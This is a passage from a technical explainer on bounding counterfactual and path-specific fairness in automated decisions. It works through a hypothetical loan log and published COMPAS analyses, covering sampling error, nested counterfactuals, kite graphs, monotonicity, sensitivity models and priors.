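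*An Automated Approach to Causal Inference in Discrete Settings* (Duarte, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2023) presents autobounds, a package that starts with an interval certain to contain every possible answer and then narrows it. If the auditor stops it early, the bounds are wider than necessary but still valid. The package also reports the most that further computing could narrow them. For the problems that Duarte and colleagues tried, it reached sharp bounds within seconds.

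### Sampling error

The calculations so far treat the rates in the log as exact. If the 1,000 applicants are a sample, both ends of the bounds are estimates. Without confounding, the lower end for the loan log is the group gap and the upper end is the sum of the two flag rates. Each has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so a cautious auditor would report 14.5% to 65.5% instead of 20% to 60%. With a million applicants, the range would be about 19.8% to 60.2%, and nearly all of its width would come from the unknown overlap.

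Sampling error can also make a fair lender look unfair. Suppose the true approval rate is 70% in both groups and no decision depends on group membership. In a log with 500 people from each group, a gap of two or three percentage points would often arise by chance. The estimated lower bound would then be above zero, and an auditor who ignored sampling error would conclude that some decisions depended on group membership.

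Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, address this problem for group gaps with a test that certifies a violation only if a lower confidence limit for the gap, not just the estimate, exceeds a tolerance chosen in advance. They applied it to 2,174 Black and white defendants whom COMPAS had rated as higher-risk, and compared the two groups' reoffending rates. At the 90% confidence level, the rate was at least 2.51 percentage points higher for Black defendants, which certifies a violation at a tolerance of 1 point but not at 3 points. The direction of the gap agrees with the claim by COMPAS's maker that a high score was no less reliable for Black defendants than for white ones.

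Tang and colleagues also offer more sensitive tests for early screening, which miss fewer violations but raise more false alarms. They advise against treating an alert from these tests as a formal finding. The same distinction between alerts and findings would be useful for counterfactual claims, where a regulator might want to investigate a lender long before it could prove a violation.

Their tests apply to a gap that the records identify, but an auditor can make the same comparison with the ends of a causal interval. If the tolerance is that 18% of decisions may depend on membership, the estimated lower bound of 20% would suggest that the lender is in violation. But the lower confidence limit of 14.5% is below the tolerance, so the auditor would have to call the case undetermined or collect more records.

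Sampling error is a bigger problem for claims about people with a particular record. If the auditor added four yes-or-no columns to the loan log and calculated a flag rate for every combination of these columns and group, the 1,000 applicants would be spread over 32 cells, with about 31 in each. A flag rate of 40% in a cell of that size has a margin of error of about 17 points either way. Sampling error can also leave the linear program with no solution. Some causal graphs require certain rates to be exactly equal, which they rarely are in a sample, so a solver given the raw rates may find no causal model that fits the log. An auditor who ignored sampling error could mistake this for proof that the assumed graph is wrong.

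## Can the influence of particular paths be bounded?

Most of the bounds so far cover every route from the protected attribute to the decision at once, but many disputes concern only one route. A court might accept a lender's use of default flags and still object if the lender treated flagged applicants in the two groups differently. Path-specific fairness was designed for such disputes, but to test it, an auditor has to measure the effect of one route separately.

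### Nested counterfactuals

A nested counterfactual gives the attribute one value on the direct path to the decision and another on the paths through the mediators, whereas an ordinary counterfactual uses the same value on every path. For example, $\hat{Y}_{0,W_1}$ is the decision an applicant would receive if the model treated them as a member of group 0 while their flag took the value it would have in group 1.

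A path-specific effect sets the applicant's group to one value along some paths and another value along the rest, which seems to require the applicant to belong to both groups at once. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020) make sense of this in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* by splitting the cause into separable components. For a deployed model, a natural split is between the group entered in the application and the group membership that shaped the applicant's life. An auditor with query access can change the first without changing the second.

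Suppose a harsher version of our lender does read the applicant's group. It approves everyone without a flag and a random half of the flagged applicants in group 0. The flag rates are still 20% in group 0 and 40% in group 1, and there is no confounding. This lender approves 90% of group 0 and 60% of group 1. If it applied its group 0 rule to the members of group 1, and they kept their own flags, it would approve the 60% without a flag and half of the other 40%, or 80% in total.

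### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Zhang and Bareinboim (2018), in *Fairness in Decision-Making*, use nested counterfactuals to divide the gap between two groups into three parts. The direct effect works through the model's own use of the attribute, and the indirect effect works through the mediators. The spurious effect is the part of the gap that comes from common causes of the attribute and the decision. With $\hat{Y}_0$ as shorthand for $\hat{Y}_{A\leftarrow 0}$, the definitions are:

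$$\begin{aligned}
SE_{0,1} &= P(\hat{Y}_0{=}1\mid A{=}1)-P(\hat{Y}_0{=}1\mid A{=}0)\\
IE_{0,1}(1) &= P(\hat{Y}_{0,W_1}{=}1\mid A{=}1)-P(\hat{Y}_0{=}1\mid A{=}1)\\
DE_{1,0}(1) &= P(\hat{Y}_{0,W_1}{=}1\mid A{=}1)-P(\hat{Y}_1{=}1\mid A{=}1)
\end{aligned}$$

The first subscript is the baseline and the second is the value being compared with it. The number in parentheses is the group of people whom the effect describes. The three effects add up to the group gap, here taken as group 1's rate minus group 0's:

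$$P(\hat{Y}{=}1\mid A{=}1)-P(\hat{Y}{=}1\mid A{=}0)=SE_{0,1}+IE_{0,1}(1)-DE_{1,0}(1).$$

The formula holds because its three effects correspond to the steps between one group's approval rate and the other's. For the harsher lender, group 0's rate is 90%. The people in group 1 would also have a rate of 90% if they had always belonged to group 0, so the spurious effect is zero. Giving them the flags they have in group 1 lowers the rate to 80%, an indirect effect of −10 points. Having the lender also treat them as group 1 lowers it to 60%. The direct effect has a minus sign in the formula because it measures this last step in reverse, as the 20 points they would gain if the lender treated them as group 0.

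We could also reverse the steps. If the lender first treats members of group 0 as group 1, their approval rate falls from 90% to 80%. Giving them group 1's flags then lowers it to 60%. Now the direct route accounts for 10 points and the indirect route for 20. Both divisions are correct, and they differ because a flag lowers the approval rate more in group 1. Plečko and Bareinboim suggest averaging the two, which would give 15 points to each route. A reported direct effect is therefore incomplete unless the auditor also states the baseline and the group.

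Zhang and Bareinboim show why the spurious effect needs its own measure. In their hypothetical example, a company hires only highly educated people, and education makes people less religious. Religious people are therefore hired less often, although religion doesn't influence the hiring decision. In a simulation with 5,000 records, the gap and the spurious effect were both −1, while the measures of direct and indirect effects were close to zero. In a second simulation, the gap was only 0.0088 because the direct and indirect effects, each about 0.8 in size, almost cancelled out.

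### When a log identifies the three effects

If the log records all the confounders, the auditor can calculate all three effects from it. The direct effect of a change from group 0 to group 1, for people in group g, is

$$DE_{0,1}(g)=\sum_{z,w}\big[P(\hat Y{=}1\mid 1,w,z)-P(\hat Y{=}1\mid 0,w,z)\big]\,P(w\mid A{=}0,z)\,P(z\mid A{=}g).$$

The bracket compares how the lender treats the two groups when their flags and confounders match. The other terms weight these comparisons by how common each combination would be.

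This is consistent with the earlier finding that we cannot distinguish World 2 from World 3 using a log. The formula needs only one potential flag per person, so it doesn't matter how $W_0$ and $W_1$ are paired. The result therefore describes a group and doesn't show what would have happened to any one applicant.

An auditor can often measure the direct effect in a deployed model without causal assumptions. The members of group 1 already have the flags they would have in group 1, so if the log holds every input, the auditor can run the attribute-swap test on every member and average the differences.

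The indirect and spurious effects are harder to separate. Our original lender ignores group membership, so its direct effect is zero and the other two add up to −20 points. In World 1, all 20 points are spurious, and in Worlds 2 and 3 they are all indirect. If the auditor puts no limit on hidden confounding, the spurious effect lies between −80 and +20 points and the indirect effect between −40 and +60. Each extra point in one effect means one fewer in the other.

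### The kite graph

The problem gets worse when an auditor wants to separate two routes that share a mediator. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that the more finely we divide an effect, the more likely it is that observational data alone cannot determine it.

Suppose banks close the savings account of everyone who gets a flag, and our lender approves anyone who has no flag or has a savings account. Its decisions are the same as before, because every flagged applicant has lost their account. A regulator accepts savings accounts as a criterion but objects to flags, because credit bureaus make mistakes. The flag now lies on both an unfair route straight to the decision and a fair route through the account.

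To measure the unfair route for group 1, the auditor has to give each applicant the flag they would have had in group 0 but leave their account as it is. The lender would then approve anyone who would have no flag in at least one of the two groups, so the result depends on both potential flags of the same person. Without confounding, the lender would approve 400 of the 500 applicants in World 2 and all 500 in World 3. It actually approves 300 in each. The unfair route therefore accounts for 20 percentage points in World 2 and 40 in World 3, although both worlds produce the same log.

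Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call this pattern the kite graph and the shared variable a "recanting witness", because the variable has to behave as if the attribute had one value on one route and a different value on the other. They prove that with such a variable, even a complete set of experiments does not in general identify the effect. Their proof uses two models with the same results in every possible experiment, but the path-specific probability is 0 in one and 1/6 in the other. If there is no such variable and no hidden confounding, experiments are enough to identify the effect.

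Small details of the graph can therefore determine whether we can isolate the effect along a particular path. Avin and colleagues give the example of AZT, an AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics and the headaches with painkillers. Pneumonia also affects survival directly, so we cannot isolate the part of AZT's effect on survival that runs through antibiotics. But in their model headaches affect survival only through painkillers, so we can isolate the part that runs through painkillers.

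A path's influence can still be bounded when the graph contains a kite. In the savings account example, the only unknown is the overlap between the two potential flags, and the unfair route accounts for between 20 and 40 points. Wu and colleagues designed their optimization method to cover kite graphs too. Linear models are an exception because each influence adds to the others and the pairing no longer matters, but an auditor would need to justify assuming linearity.

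### Sampling the possible causal models

*Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to bound these effects for a deployed system. It draws a large sample of causal models and examines how the effect varies among them, instead of searching for the most extreme models that fit a log.

The first step is to learn the causal graph. An algorithm called Fast Causal Inference removes the connection between two variables if the data show that they become independent once others are held fixed. Usually several graphs remain possible, so the researchers rule some out with background knowledge, such as that a criminal charge cannot change someone's age. If more than one graph is left, the method samples from all of them.

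Next, they limit the number of states each hidden cause can take, which loses nothing, for the reason given earlier. If a hidden cause belongs to a connected cluster of four yes-or-no variables, $2^4+1=17$ states are enough.

The sampling then proceeds in rounds. Each round assigns every record a hidden state, builds equations that match the records as well as possible, and draws new probabilities for the hidden states. Each round therefore produces one possible causal model and one value for the effect. For the COMPAS study, Rho and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 rounds, kept the next 4,000 and reported the range containing the middle 95% of the values.

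The first test of the method used 50,000 simulated records with four yes-or-no variables. The true model had no hidden confounders, but the learned graph allowed for two because the data could not rule them out. The 95% ranges for the direct, indirect and spurious effects all contained the true values. This is a useful check that the method works as intended, but a single simulated dataset cannot show how often such ranges would miss the true values.

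### The COMPAS intervals

Rho and colleagues then applied the method to ProPublica's COMPAS records. They reduced every variable to two values. Race is African-American or other, age is under or over 30, prior offences number at most two or more than two, and the charge is a misdemeanour or a felony. A COMPAS score, which runs from 1 to 10, counts as high if it is above 5.

The table gives their main results as changes in the probability of a high score, so a positive number is bad for the defendant.

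| Effect | What changes, and for whom | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Race, spurious | Baseline: everyone is in the "other" group. African-American defendants minus others | 0.2348 to 0.2771 |
| Age, direct | Baseline: over 30. COMPAS treats defendants over 30 as under 30, with the same records | 0.0333 to 0.4511 |
| Age, indirect | Baseline: under 30. Defendants over 30 get the records they have as over-30s | −0.1113 to −0.0352 |
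| Age, spurious | Baseline: everyone is under 30. Defendants over 30 minus those under 30 | −0.2609 to 0.3164 |
| Sex, indirect | Baseline: female. Men get the records they have as men | −0.0196 to 0.1656 |
| Sex, spurious | Baseline: everyone is female. Men minus women | −0.1284 to 0.1521 |

The direct and indirect effects of race and the direct effect of sex are exactly zero. The overall gaps are 0.2544 for race, −0.2018 for age and 0.0629 for sex.

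Being young appears to raise the score directly, by between 3 and 45 points. The spurious effect of age could be large in either direction. The paper's abstract describes the positive spurious effect of race as one of its main findings.

They also estimated the effect that matters for counterfactual fairness, which compares people with the same record. Women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences would be 8 to 47 percentage points more likely to get a high score if they were men. Women charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences would be 2 to 41 percentage points less likely to get one if they were men. An average over all women could hide both effects.

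### How much comes from the assumptions?

The direct and indirect effects of race must be zero whatever the scores are, because the graph that Rho and colleagues settled on has no causal path from race to the score. The spurious effect is therefore the whole group gap. Its range contains the observed gap of 0.2544 and is the same as the range the paper lists for the gap itself. The sampling therefore adds nothing about race to a comparison of the two groups' scores.

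With weaker assumptions, the result for race would be far less precise. If race could affect the score and hidden confounding were unrestricted, the spurious effect could be anywhere from −0.235 to 0.765, because about 23.5% of the other defendants had high scores.

Whether race has any direct or indirect effect depends mainly on which causal graph is right. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) uses records from the same county but assumes a different graph, in which race can influence both a defendant's criminal record and the prediction, with no hidden confounding between them. Treating white defendants as non-white would raise their rate of high-risk predictions by 6 points (plus or minus 2.96), even with the same records. Giving them the records they would have had as non-white defendants would add 7.73 points (plus or minus 1.53). Differences in age and sex account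 for another 3.75 points (plus or minus 1.58). The white and non-white groups differ slightly from the groups in Rho and colleagues' study, so the effect sizes are not closely comparable.

Rho and colleagues acknowledge that their findings depend on the graph and that another algorithm might have produced a slightly different one. Their introductory diagram includes a path from race to criminal records, because judges may treat the same behaviour more strictly when the defendant is Black. An auditor who finds that path plausible has good reason to doubt the estimates of zero.

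The ranges also differ from the worst-case bounds described earlier. Rho and colleagues describe a 95% range as covering 95% of the causal models that could have generated the data. There are infinitely many such models, so defining 95% of them requires a prior, a rule that assigns each model a weight before anyone looks at the data. In the loan log without confounding, the share of decisions that depend on group membership had sharp bounds of 20% (World 2) and 60% (World 3). If every possible overlap between the two potential flags is equally likely, the middle 95% of the shares runs from 21% to 59%. This range excludes both worlds, although both fit the log perfectly. A prior that favoured overlaps near the middle would exclude many more worlds, even with a longer log.

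Rho and colleagues suggest using the smallest and largest sampled values to approximate the worst case. But the sampler may miss the most extreme models, and the range would then still be too narrow. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) instead bounds the three effects within a sensitivity framework for hidden confounding.

A further problem with the age results is that some of the sampled models evidently do not fit the log well. The log determines the age gap, −0.2018, apart from a small sampling error, but the models give a range of −0.3399 to −0.1413, far wider than sampling error should allow with thousands of defendants. For people under 30, the sampled rate of high scores stayed between about 0.46 and 0.49, close to the observed 0.47, so the mismatch is probably among people over 30.

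Other versions of the direct effect for age do not clearly support the one in the table. For a change from under 30 to over 30, the paper reports a range of −0.2354 to 0.0009, which mostly corresponds to lower scores for older people but just includes zero. Without conditioning on the defendants' actual age, the range is −0.0043 to 0.0983, mostly in the opposite direction. Effects can differ between baselines and groups, as in the example of the harsher lender. A penalty for youth is consistent with the earlier reconstruction of the COMPAS formula, but these intervals add little to that evidence.

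Reducing the variables to two values makes these results harder to interpret. A defendant aged 18 counts as the same age as one aged 29, and three prior offences count the same as thirty. The two-value age variable therefore misses much of the influence of age. If African-American defendants are younger within each age group, part of the race gap may reflect age. ProPublica's regression has the same weakness. The method can handle more values, but Rho and colleagues used two to save computing time. They also warn that the results would have been entirely different if they had compared Hispanic defendants with everyone else.

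### Who decides which paths are unfair?

People who agree on the graph and the estimates could still disagree about whether COMPAS is counterfactually fair, because they may disagree about which paths count. Under Kusner and colleagues' definition, only causal paths from race count. Rho and colleagues' graph has none, so COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race by that definition. If spurious paths also count, the same results show a violation of 23 to 28 points.

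Both positions are reasonable. One could say that a difference is not an effect of race if it arises because race and the score are both linked to where people live. Rho and colleagues argue that spurious paths should count when the outcome is an algorithm's score, because the algorithm could infer a person's postcode and use it to disadvantage African-American defendants. Better data or tighter bounds would not settle the dispute, because the two sides already agree on the numbers.

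The age results also depend on which paths are considered unfair. If only the direct path is unfair, the range for all defendants is −0.0043 to 0.0983, which includes zero, so there may be no violation. If the path through prior offences is unfair, the range is 0.0513 to 0.2426, which excludes zero. One could defend using prior offences as evidence about future crime, or object that older people have had more years to acquire a record.

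Courts often have to make such choices under the doctrine of business necessity, which lets an organisation use some factors correlated with a protected attribute if they are relevant to its work. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* describes a hypothetical court that rejects the path from race through criminal records, so the indirect effect of 7.73 points is a violation. *Mind the Gap* (2024) uses the same COMPAS data but describes a court that accepts this path, so the indirect effect of race on the score raises no concern. Both analyses still find a direct effect of race that neither court would allow.

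A small difference in scores can become a large difference in decisions. A court that detains everyone with an estimated risk above 50% would release a defendant at 49% and detain one at 51%. *Mind the Gap* finds that applying such a cut-off to COMPAS scores enlarged the differences along the indirect path. A court that had accepted this path would still need to decide whether to accept the extra disparity.

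## Which assumptions or extra data narrow the bounds?

If there is no confounding, between 20% and 60% of the decisions in the loan log depend on group membership. If hidden confounding is unrestricted, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. An auditor can narrow these ranges only with further assumptions or different data. Each assumption rules out some possibilities that fit the log, so it helps only if people accept that those possibilities are false.

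### Monotonicity

Monotonicity narrows the bounds the most. It assumes that being in group 1 never removes a flag, so everyone who would be flagged in group 0 would also be flagged in group 1. The overlap b then takes its highest possible value, 0.2. Without confounding, the share of decisions that depend on group membership is exactly 0.6 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.2, or 20%, which rules out World 3 but not World 2.

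This exact answer needs both assumptions. Tian and Pearl show in *Probabilities of Causation* that if confounding is unrestricted, assuming monotonicity adds nothing to what we can learn from a log about the probability of necessity. The table gives the share of the 200 declined applicants in group 1 who would have received a loan if they had been in group 0. The middle row assumes that if everyone in group 1 had been in group 0, their approval rate would have been within 10 percentage points of group 0's actual rate of 80%.

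| Assumption about confounding | Without monotonicity | With monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 0% to 100% |
| Within 10 points | 25% to 100% | 25% to 75% |
| No confounding | 50% to 100% | 50% |

Courts have often used a similar calculation to hold an exposure responsible for a disease if it more than doubles the risk, because the probability of necessity is then above 50%. Tian and Pearl point out that this reasoning assumes no confounding, and that without monotonicity it gives only a lower limit on that probability. In the loan log, flags are twice as common in group 1 as in group 0, which is exactly the courts' threshold.

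A log can sometimes refute monotonicity. If monotonicity holds and there is no confounding, flags must be at least as common in group 1 as in group 0, both overall and within every region or age band the log records. Without confounding, one clear reversal would therefore refute the assumption. But the log cannot confirm it, since Worlds 2 and 3 produce the same records.

An experiment would allow a second test of monotonicity. Overall, 30% of applicants have flags. Under monotonicity, Tian and Pearl's inequalities imply that at least 30% would have flags if everyone were in group 1, and at most 30% if everyone were in group 0. World 3 passes this test, with rates of 40% and 20%, even though it badly violates monotonicity.

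Monotonicity fails if membership in group 1 spares anyone a flag, and such exceptions are easy to imagine. A charity might offer debt advice only to members of group 1, which would help some of them avoid a flag. A few exceptions have a limited effect. For every 1% of applicants whom membership spares a flag, the share of decisions that depend on membership rises by two percentage points, so if membership spares 2%, the share rises from 20% to 24%. An auditor who cannot defend strict monotonicity could instead defend a limit on the number of exceptions. *Probabilities of Causation for Continuous Outcomes* (2026) recommends bounds for cases where monotonicity is not credible.

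### If flags are partly a matter of chance

So far, we have assumed that an applicant's background factors completely determine their flag in each group. Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, study models in which some chance remains even after every cause is fixed. In these models, an applicant's flags in the two groups are like two separate draws, with odds that depend on their background. Ordinary monotonicity fits these models poorly because it requires probabilities of exactly 0 or 1.

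This change does not narrow the bounds by itself, because the two kinds of model allow exactly the same combinations of group and potential outcomes, as Watson and Beckers prove. But it makes new assumptions possible, such as their margin condition, which keeps every person's chances some distance from 0 and 1. If every applicant's chance of a flag is between 10% and 90% in either group, and there is no confounding, the range for the loan log shrinks from 20–60% to 34–50%.

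The log can rule out a margin that is too large. Only 20% of group 0 have flags, so some people must have less than a 25% chance of one. With a margin of exactly 20%, the range narrows to a single value, 44%, which we obtained earlier by treating the two potential flags as independent.

A weaker form of monotonicity assumes only that each applicant's chance of a flag is at least as high in group 1 as in group 0. For the unconfounded loan log, this gives bounds of 20% to 50%. It allows for individual luck, though the charity could still violate it.

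These ranges include differences due to chance as well as those due to group membership. If every applicant had a 30% chance of a flag in both groups, two independent draws would differ for 42% of them, even though membership had no influence. The rise in the lower limit from 20% to 34% is therefore not evidence of more discrimination. An auditor would also have to argue that chance really does decide some debts. If the apparent chance is an illness or a lost job that the log omits, the two draws are not independent.

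### Limits on hidden confounding

An auditor who cannot rule out confounding can assume a limit on it, expressed as a sensitivity parameter δ. Suppose group 1's approval rate would have been within δ of group 0's observed 80% if its members had been in group 0. Their actual rate is 60%, so the effect of membership in group 1 on their approval rate is within δ of −0.2. If δ is 0.05, membership lowers their approval rate by 15 to 25 percentage points. The auditor can conclude that the effect is negative only if δ is below 0.2. World 1 is exactly at that limit, because group 1's approval rate there would have been 60% in either group.

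The log cannot contradict any particular choice of δ, and hardly anyone has direct knowledge of a counterfactual approval rate. Many methods therefore limit something that is easier to discuss, which is how strongly the hidden cause is linked to group membership. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, uses a parameter Γ of at least 1:

$$\frac{1}{\Gamma}\;\le\;\frac{P(A{=}1\mid z,u)\,/\,P(A{=}0\mid z,u)}{P(A{=}1\mid z)\,/\,P(A{=}0\mid z)}\;\le\;\Gamma.$$

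Once we know a person's observed confounders z, learning their hidden background u can multiply or divide the odds that they belong to group 1 by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. The groups in the loan log are the same size, so the odds start at 1 to 1.

| Γ | Chance of being in group 1, given the hidden cause | Group 1's approval rate, had its members been in group 0 | Effect of membership on that rate, in points |
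|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 80% | −20 |
| 1.2 | 45% to 55% | 76% to 83% | −23 to −16 |
| 1.5 | 40% to 60% | 70% to 87% | −27 to −10 |
| 2 | 33% to 67% | 60% to 90% | −30 to 0 |
| 3 | 25% to 75% | 40% to 93% | −33 to +20 |

The interval first reaches zero at a value of 2. This matches World 1, where two-thirds of the applicants from towns with a closed employer belong to group 1. A hidden cause would therefore have to be at least this strong to explain the whole gap.

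Watson and Beckers cap the same link in terms of probabilities. For example, a cap of 10 percentage points either side of the average would correspond here to a Γ of 1.5. They prefer to limit this link rather than the hidden cause's effect on the outcome because researchers can at least partly control who receives a treatment. That reason doesn't apply to race or sex, which researchers don't assign.

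Analysts often choose a value by comparing the hidden cause with observed ones. Suppose the log records region, and learning an applicant's region changes the odds of membership by a factor of at most 1.4. If the auditor assumes that no hidden cause is stronger than region, group 1 loses between 12 and 26 points because of membership. The auditor could instead allow for a hidden cause twice as strong, or report only the breaking point of 2 and let others judge whether it is plausible.

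Benchmarks of this kind are useful but easy to misuse. The strength of recorded variables is weak evidence of the strength of unrecorded ones, particularly if the lender chose what to record. If a lender's log contained only weak confounders, the benchmark would be low and the conclusion would seem more certain than the log justifies.

### Sensitivity analysis for separate paths

Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel extend this approach to direct, indirect and spurious effects in *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*. They allow hidden causes to link the protected attribute to the mediators, to the outcome and to the observed confounders. These effects are defined with nested counterfactuals, which ordinary sensitivity models cannot handle, so they first break each effect into a part that the data identify and parts that involve only one intervention at a time. They then bound each single-intervention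 part using one parameter for the mediator, $\Gamma_M$, and another for the outcome, $\Gamma_Y$. For a deployed model whose inputs are all known, only $\Gamma_M$ matters, because hidden causes can affect the decision only through the inputs.

They also trained neural networks to keep the worst case within these bounds close to zero. The table shows the bounds for three networks on synthetic data with strong hidden confounding. Each figure is an average over five training runs.

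| Network | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair if there is no hidden confounding | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair in the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The middle row shows why the assumption matters, because the developer would have believed the network was fair even though the average bounds on its direct effect exclude zero. However, both ends of that interval varied by about 0.05 between runs, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. In other synthetic tests, the bounds contained the true effects as long as the sensitivity parameter was large enough, but an auditor of a real system cannot check whether it is.

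With data from a US survey of prison inmates, an ordinary network predicted much longer sentences for non-white drug offenders than for white ones, while the worst-case network predicted similar lengths. We would hope for similar averages, but nobody knows the true causal effects in these data. The method also applies to group averages and does not show how one person's potential outcomes are paired, so even with $\Gamma_M$ equal to 1, it could not distinguish World 2 from World 3.

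### Correlated errors

Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, study counterfactual fairness under an additive noise model, which assumes that each variable is a function of its recorded causes plus an error term. This assumption matches each person's actual outcome to a single counterfactual outcome, because the person's error terms are the same in both cases.

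The main example from Kilbertus and colleagues uses the law school data. In their model, race influences students' earlier grades and admission test scores, and grades also influence test scores. An analyst fits the model assuming that the errors for grades and test scores are independent, then trains a predictor that uses only those errors. This predictor is counterfactually fair if the model is right. Kilbertus and colleagues then suppose that the errors have a correlation p, refit the model and generate each student's counterfactual record. They measure unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction. For more than two variables, they cap every correlation at $p_{\max}$ and search for the combination that maximizes unfairness.

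In the law school data, measured unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, climbed slowly between about 0.1 and 0.9, and then rose again. The curve was similar in a survey of UK National Health Service staff, with race as the protected attribute and health as the outcome. In both datasets, two ordinary predictors had higher measured unfairness than the fair predictor had at any level of confounding.

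That comparison scores the two kinds of predictor differently. The fair predictor's score measures how much its own predictions change between worlds, while an ordinary predictor's score measures how far its predictions differ from the fair predictor's in the actual world. An ordinary predictor could therefore get a bad score just by being more accurate.

It is also unclear how much of the curve reflects confounding. Suppose being in group 1 lowers a student's grade by 1, and the test score equals the grade plus an error. The grade has its own error, both errors have a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. An analyst who ignores the correlation will estimate a weight of 1.5 on the grade and 0.5 on group membership, when the correct weights are 1 and 0. Moving a student from group 1 to group 0 raises their grade by 1, and therefore their test score by 1. The wrong equation predicts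 the same rise (1.5 − 0.5 = 1), so the estimated error does not change and a predictor based on it is still counterfactually fair.

With linear equations like these and no hidden cause of group membership, this cancellation happens at any correlation. The measured unfairness may therefore come mostly from models that fit the data imperfectly. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the initial jump and numerical instability caused the final rise.

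The experiments do not cover a hidden cause that links the protected attribute to an input, as in World 1. The loan log has only one mediator, so that mediator's error has no other error to correlate with. An auditor who used only this method could get a reassuring result while ignoring the most important dispute about the log.

### A probability of fairness

Kim, Cho and Lee (2026) argue in *Beyond Bounds* that worst-case intervals are often too wide to be useful. They estimate the probability that a model is counterfactually fair, given a prior over the causal models that fit the data. Rho and colleagues also use a prior but report a range for each effect.

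Kim and colleagues use conditional independencies to reduce the number of unknowns, and show that the parameters compatible with the data form a convex polytope, a region with flat faces and no dents, such as a cube. Without confounding, the loan log's polytope is a line segment along which the overlap b runs from 0 to 0.2. With unrestricted confounding, it is a four-dimensional box, because each of the four combinations of group and flag can split in any proportion between people whose flag would change and those whose flag would not.

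The method explores such a region with a random walk called Hit-and-Run. From a point inside the region, the walk draws a line in a random direction, finds the two points where it crosses the boundary, jumps to a random point between them and repeats. Each point it lands on is a possible world. The probability of fairness is the share of these worlds in which the model is fair, weighted by the prior.

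The loan log shows how much the prior matters. Suppose a regulator allows at most 30% of a lender's decisions to depend on membership. Without confounding, the lender meets this standard if b is at least 0.15.

| Prior on the overlap b | Probability that the lender meets the standard |
|---|---|
| Weight falls steadily to zero at b = 0.2 | 6% |
| All values equally likely | 25% |
| Weight rises steadily from zero at b = 0 | 44% |

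If confounding is unrestricted and every point in the four-dimensional box is equally likely, the probability is 11%. All four figures come from the same log, and adding a million applicants to it would barely change them. If the regulator required that no decision depend on membership, the probability would be zero in every case. World 1 meets that standard, but a single point in a continuous region has zero probability.

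Kim and colleagues present the probability as a complement to worst-case bounds, and it is best used that way. A regulator with 50 lenders to investigate could rank them by this probability if it used the same prior for all of them. The probability would be weak grounds for a penalty, because the lender could choose another reasonable prior and get a different probability, whereas both sides would get the same bounds.

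### The causal graph and the form of the equations

An auditor may not know which arrows belong in the graph. Even after background knowledge has ruled out some graphs, several may remain possible, and they may differ in the direction of an arrow.

Zuo, Li and colleagues (2024) work with such a set of graphs in *Interventional Fairness on Partially Known Causal Graphs*. They show that one can sometimes calculate the effect of intervening on the protected attribute without knowing the direction of every arrow. The ambiguity can be serious if the undirected link is between the attribute and one of the model's inputs, because the auditor does not know whether the input would change with the attribute.

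This approach relaxes only one assumption. Zuo and colleagues still assume that there are no hidden confounders and that selection has not distorted the data. They also test interventional fairness rather than counterfactual fairness, partly because counterfactual fairness requires the full structural equations. Interventional fairness compares the model's predictions for a whole population under different settings of the attribute.

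A log that records the right variables can contradict the assumption that an arrow is missing. Someone who defends the lender with World 1 claims that home town explains the whole gap. If that were true, flags would be equally common in both groups within each town, and the auditor could check this if the log recorded home town.

The form of the equations is harder to test. Ma, Melnychuk and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent End-to-End Estimation for Counterfactual Fairness*, warn that without explicit assumptions about counterfactuals, nobody can reliably achieve counterfactual fairness, even with infinite data. Their method, as described in a 2023 version of the paper, requires the observed confounders to account for every common cause of the attribute and the mediator. People with any combination of these confounders must have some chance of being in either group, and the mediator must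 be a single number that always rises, or always falls, as one background factor rises.

The last condition makes the equation a bijective generation mechanism. *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned Structural Causal Models* (2023) defines this as an equation that can be inverted, so the mediator and its recorded causes determine the background factor exactly. The flag in World 2 does not qualify, as noted earlier.

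Even with all these conditions, Ma and colleagues get two possible answers. Suppose risk scores follow a bell curve with an average of 60 in group 1 and 50 in group 0, and a standard deviation of 10 in both. An applicant in group 1 scores 70, higher than about 84% of the group. In group 0, they would either keep the same rank and score 60, or have the mirror-image rank and score 40. A lender that approves scores below 55 would decline them at 60 and approve them at 40. Plečko and Bareinboim's salary models, described earlier, differ in the same way.

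Ma and colleagues deal with this by training ten networks to generate counterfactuals and penalising the predictor for the worst result. This protects against both answers, but not if the condition itself is false. In the case raised earlier, where each person has a separate background factor for each group, someone who scores 70 in group 1 could have almost any score in group 0, and nobody could detect this from the logs.

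On the COMPAS data, their predictor rated 35.2% of Black defendants who did not reoffend as high-risk, compared with 42.0% for COMPAS. This is an improvement on an important measure, but the measure compares predictions with recorded outcomes, so it doesn't show that the predictor would treat the same defendants alike if their race were different.

### Richer records

An auditor can sometimes replace an assumption with data from another column in the log. Suppose the lender also recorded whether a flood had damaged each applicant's home. Suppose too that 100 people in each group had flood damage, and that group membership had no influence on who did.

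| | Flagged in group 0 | Flagged in group 1 | Share of decisions that depend on membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flooded | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 10% to 30% |
| Not flooded | 20 of 400 | 110 of 400 | 22.5% to 32.5% |
| All applicants | 100 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 20% to 32% |

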